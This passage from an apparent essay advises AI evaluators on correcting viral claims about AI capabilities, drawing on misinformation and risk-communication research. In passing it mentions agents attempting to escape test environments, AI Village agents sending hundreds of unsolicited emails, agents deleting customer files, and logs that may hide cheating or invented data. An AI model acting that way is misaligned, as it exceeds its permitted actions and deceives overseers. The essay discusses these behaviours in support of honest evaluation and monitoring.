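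Explaining why somebody made the false claim seems to help less. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found no evidence that corrections worked better when they attributed the claim to a lie or an honest mistake. An evaluator with limited space should describe the test conditions rather than explain how the false claim arose.

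Whether a correction states the myth or the fact first matters little. In one of four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021), 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on human-caused climate change, followed by a correction. Their average scores for accurate beliefs, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.54 when the correction gave the myth first, 3.64 when it gave the fact first and 3.50 when it left out the myth. The order did affect answers to one question. The correction said that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but people who saw the myth first estimated 77%, while those who saw the fact first estimated 89%. If a correction depends on one number, it may be safer to start with that number.

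Researchers once feared that repeating a myth to correct it would strengthen belief in it, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that recent studies have not consistently found this effect. An evaluator can quote a viral claim once without much worry, as long as the correction is more prominent.

Florian Zimmermann, one of the three economists, thinks fact-checking isn't enough and wants people to answer false stories with equally emotional true ones. His experiments didn't test this advice, and the best evidence is against it. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, compared plain corrections with corrections told as stories in three experiments with 2,279 people. In one, a news report blamed a wildfire on arson. The plain correction said an investigation had traced the fire to a fallen line from a rotten power pole. The story version followed a fire chief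 who inspected the scene, noticed the rot and worked out the cause. Readers in a pilot study found the stories more vivid, but the stories corrected people's beliefs no better than the plain versions, either immediately or two days later. A true story as moving as the false one might do better, but evaluators don't need to look for one.

### Six of 20 or 30%?

Correcting a viral example usually means giving people a rate, and much of the research on how to do this comes from medicine. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses breast cancer screening as an example. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. The test is positive for 80 of them and for 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or about 8%, have the disease.

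The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. Suppose it flags 1,030 of 10,000 jobs, and an agent tried to escape its test environment in 80 of the flagged jobs. A headline about "1,030 AI escape attempts" would overstate the number by a factor of almost 13.

People find Bayesian reasoning problems easier with counts than with probabilities, but still hard. A meta-analysis cited in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that 24% of participants solved them with counts and 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed with counts had turned them back into probabilities. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% succeeded with counts and 14% with probabilities when the numbers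 matched their experience. When the numbers didn't match, those figures fell to 9% and 2%. This is a bad sign for explaining AI results, since most people have no experience of how often an agent succeeds at hacking.

The study closest to AI in subject found no clear benefit from using counts instead of percentages. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* gave people a similar problem about internet security. When asked for the total number of positive results, 26% of people answered correctly with counts and 23% with percentages, a difference that could be due to chance. On the harder question of how likely a positive result was to be correct, about 15% answered correctly with either format. So evaluators should do the calculation themselves and publish the answer.

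For a single success rate, the choice between a count and a percentage matters less. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends either, as long as readers know which group and period the number describes. By that standard, "a 30% chance of hacking a bank" is a poor description because readers can't tell what kind of attempt the 30% refers to.

Counts also show how small an AI test was. "6 of 20" and "30%" are the same rate, but only the count lets readers see that the rate is imprecise. Evaluators therefore shouldn't copy the medical habit of converting everything to "out of 100", because rewriting 6 of 20 as "30 out of 100" makes the test look five times larger. A rate from thousands of attempts can safely be written as "3 in 1,000".

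Leaving out the number of attempts tends to frighten people. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites evidence that people overestimate a risk when they see only the number of cases. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people also gave higher and less accurate estimates of a risk when they read only a verbal description than when they also saw a number, especially if the risk was low. "AI agents sometimes delete customers' files" could therefore cause more alarm than "agents deleted files in 3 of 10,000 jobs".

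Counts become awkward when officials have to combine several tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, found that counts suit single medical tests but that odds and likelihood ratios are better for sequences of tests. Suppose an official gives odds of 1 to 4 that a model can break into a certain kind of network. If one test result is 5 times as likely if the model can break in than if it can't, and the result of a separate test is 3 times as likely, the odds are multiplied by 15 and become 15 to 4, a probability of about 79%. Multiplying the ratios works only if the tests are independent, and two tests by the same team on similar networks may not be.

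### Does humanlike language mislead people?

Critics often blame misleading impressions of AI on words such as "thinks" and "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used humanlike language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half replaced it with phrases like "the mechanisms behind them".

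The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave another group (97 people in the analysis) unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The first result is more reliable because the survey asked the same question about society before and after the reading. The questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later ones may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading.

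All 815 people in the analysis had passed a reading test, the articles were neutral explainers, and the study measured opinions immediately after people read them. Years of headlines about machines that "want" things could still have an effect. But an evaluator with limited time to improve a press release should use it to describe what the system did and under what conditions. How a company presents the product may matter more than how an article describes it, since people in an earlier experiment were less likely to use AI for everything when it appeared as a "black box" instead of a chatbot.

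### What evaluators should publish

Nobody can correct a viral claim with details that the original testers never recorded. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for long, real-world tests of agents, each meant to prevent a particular mistake.

| Recommendation | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| State what the test measures and what a success would show | Taking a finished product as proof of a good one |
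| Record when, why and how people stepped in | Crediting the agent with human work |
| Analyse and release the logs | Overlooking cheating or invented data behind a success |
| Monitor the run as it happens | Finding out about a harmful action too late to stop it |
| Do dry runs first | Blaming the agent for faults in the setup |
| Report the cost | Misjudging who could afford to repeat the result |

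Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published test of this kind lacks at least one of four basics: a clear definition of what it measures, a record of human help, public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability. Releasing logs has limits, because a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens and nobody can be sure of having found everything important in them. Monitoring would have helped when agents in the AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

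Costs are easier to interpret alongside success rates. If failed attempts are easy to spot and throw away, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time at $25 an attempt costs $250 per success, while one that succeeds 80% of the time at $400 an attempt costs $500. A spammer would choose the unreliable agent, but a business that can't easily check the work would probably pay for the reliable one.

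A company could follow all six recommendations and still publish only its best run. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting success over many attempts where that is feasible, but don't make it one of the six. Evaluators should also report the number of full attempts, and ideally announce that number before they start.

For benchmarks, Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four items. The first is what a higher score is supposed to mean. It prevents people from treating equal scores on different tests as equal ability. In a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing, the chance of a correct answer is

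1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model that gets 60% on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 0.4. A model that gets 60% on questions of difficulty 1 has an ability of about 1.4. On those harder questions, the weaker model would get only about 36%. A headline that both models "scored 60%" would hide this.

Evaluators also record on the card which skills each question requires, so that people don't attribute a failure to the wrong skill. When Jo and Wilson assumed that recommending films takes social reasoning but didn't count world knowledge as a separate skill, the models seemed bad at social reasoning. Once they added world knowledge, the same answers produced much higher estimates of social reasoning. Evaluators must then list what they varied and what they held fixed, such as the wording of questions or the model's settings,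 so readers don't mistake the effect of one prompt for a property of the model. Finally, evaluators should repeat the analysis under other reasonable assumptions to catch conclusions that depend on the statistician's choices.

Jo and Wilson accept the use of benchmarks as a quick way to compare versions, which developers might say needs no theory behind it. But they point out that people often reuse scores far from their original context to make claims about progress or safety. A score that goes viral is an extreme case of this reuse. Neither the card nor the six recommendations specifically includes the model version and test date, which readers need to tell whether a result is out of date.

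### Rewriting "AI hacked a bank network"

Suppose a clip with the caption "AI hacked a bank network" gets millions of views, and a minister asks a government testing team whether it is true. All the details in this example are invented. The team could reply in 120 words:

> In October 2026, an AI agent broke into a test copy of a bank's network and stole $5 million from its imaginary customers. It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. Standard automated hacking tools, given the same access and time, succeeded in none of their 20 attempts. The testers gave the agent a staff password and switched off its safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The model came out in September 2026, and newer ones may do better. These results show a danger to poorly defended networks, but they don't show that AI can rob a real bank. We would be more worried if the agent succeeded against active defenders,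 and less worried if existing tools did as well in a larger test.

The briefing includes the theft because it happened and is the part the minister will remember. The words "test copy" and "imaginary customers" correct the caption immediately, so readers don't have to finish the briefing to learn that no bank lost money.

The team should check that the numbers support each sentence. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 15 to 52%. If the agent and the existing tools were equally good, the agent would have all six successes only about 1% of the time. If there were only two successes, the agent would have both 24% of the time, and the team could no longer suggest that the agent was better. If the clip came from a company that hasn't disclosed its attempts, the briefing should include that fact instead of the count.

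A viral failure needs the same treatment. Suppose people are sharing a screenshot of a chatbot that added up a restaurant bill incorrectly. Two sentences could be enough:

> A chatbot released in March 2026 did add up this bill incorrectly. In a test that May, it got 14 of 200 similar bills wrong without tools and 1 of 200 wrong with a calculator. People using their phones got 5 of 200 wrong. Users should turn the calculator on, but the mistake is weak evidence about the chatbot's other skills, and a newer version would need its own test.

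Most of the advice behind these texts comes from other fields.

| Advice | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid humanlike language | Articles about AI | Little or no immediate effect |
| Explain what happened instead | Mostly invented events and health claims | Helps, but doesn't remove the false belief |
| Put figures next to a vivid case | British policy debates | Sometimes softens a negative anecdote |
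| Use counts | Mostly medical tests | Helps people combine several numbers |
| Give attempts, conditions and cost | Not yet tested on readers | Follows from statistics and evaluators' experience |

*Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support* reports three experiments with 901 people in the UK on policies such as meat taxes and 20 mph speed limits. Negative anecdotes lowered support, while positive anecdotes and positive statistics didn't significantly raise it. If people respond to AI similarly, stories of failure and danger will affect their views more than stories of success, and adding a count of cases will only partly offset the negative stories.

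### Will anyone read it?

A 120-word briefing is still much longer than "AI hacked a bank network", and most people who saw the clip will never see the correction. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting the most important facts in the headline and the conditions and costs below it. A headline such as "AI agent robs a test copy of a bank in 6 of 20 attempts" takes a few seconds to read and still makes sense as a screenshot.

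It's less clear how much detail to give those who keep reading. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a meta-analysis in which false beliefs persisted more when corrections were more detailed. That may be because researchers write longer corrections for myths that are harder to dispel. Until someone tests this on AI claims, a sensible rule is to include a detail only if leaving it out would change the reader's conclusion. Under that rule, a correction would include the staff password but not the name of the agent's software.

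Another reason to keep the case in the text is that people in an earlier experiment forgot statistics more often than stories. If a week later a reader remembers only the robbery and the words "test copy", they will still remember the most important correction.

### Quick claims and slow tests

Anyone can post a clip in a minute, but a careful test of an agent can take weeks. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition makes a claim more believable and that the first few exposures increase belief the most, so even a perfect correction may be too late if it takes a month.

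Evaluators can respond within hours, before running a full test, by publishing what they know, what the company hasn't disclosed and when they expect results. If the example is a chatbot's answer, they can run the same prompt a few hundred times by the next day. They can also warn people in advance, which psychologists call prebunking. The effects last at least a week, and up to three months or more with reminders. For instance, before a demonstration, the presenter could tell legislators that the prompt they are about to see worked well in rehearsal, and say how many others didn't.

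Officials must sometimes act before any results exist. In this "evidence dilemma," as Bengio and colleagues call it, acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Evaluators who issue a quick correction should therefore distinguish easy precautions from lasting ones. An unconfirmed clip is enough reason for a bank to check its passwords the same day, but not for a legislature to write a licensing law.

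### Evaluators with interests of their own

Evaluators can have a stake in their results, and audiences notice this. AI companies test their own products, campaign groups test what worries them, and even a government institute may want a larger budget. In *Don't believe them!*, questioning a source's credibility reduced people's reliance on its false claims, and combining this with a factual correction worked best. But questioning credibility could turn people against a true claim from a company with something to sell, so evaluators should point out a source's interest only alongside evidence about the claim itself.

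*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to give outsiders access to models before release. Such access makes evaluators dependent on the company, which can withdraw it from a critic. METR's investigators, for example, could study the Hugging Face attack from the inside only because OpenAI let them into its offices. Readers should therefore find out who paid for a test, who provided the model and whether the company could change or block the report.

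Public logs make it easier for a hostile reader to verify the claim. Evaluators could also invite someone with the opposite interest to check the result before they publish it. If a company that sells AI agents and a group that wants to restrict them both accept "6 of 20", the minister has less reason to worry about either one's motives.

### When a correction makes people complacent

A correction can make people underestimate a danger. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts under the test conditions. Someone who saw the viral clip might guess 40%, then read that the bank was fake and lower their estimate to 5%. Their error would grow from 10 to 25 percentage points. This would count as a success in a study that measured only whether the correction reduced belief in the claim.

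Training people to spot misinformation can have a similar side effect. Van der Linden and colleagues report that some methods made people slightly more suspicious of accurate news, although this may be partly because the studies showed them more false items than true ones. An institute that publishes only debunkings of AI scares could teach its readers to dismiss the next warning. It should be just as quick to correct people who underestimate AI, such as when a joke about a chatbot's arithmetic is still circulating months after a newer model no longer makes the mistake.

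To avoid making readers complacent, the invented briefing describes the remaining danger to poorly defended networks before it rules out the robbery of a real bank. The team could easily check whether readers take it that way by showing it to 20 or 30 officials from other departments before sending it, and asking them how many attempts succeeded and whether the agent could break into a defended bank. The correct answer to the second question is that nobody knows yet, so if most of the officials answer "no", the briefing is too reassuring and the team should rewrite it.
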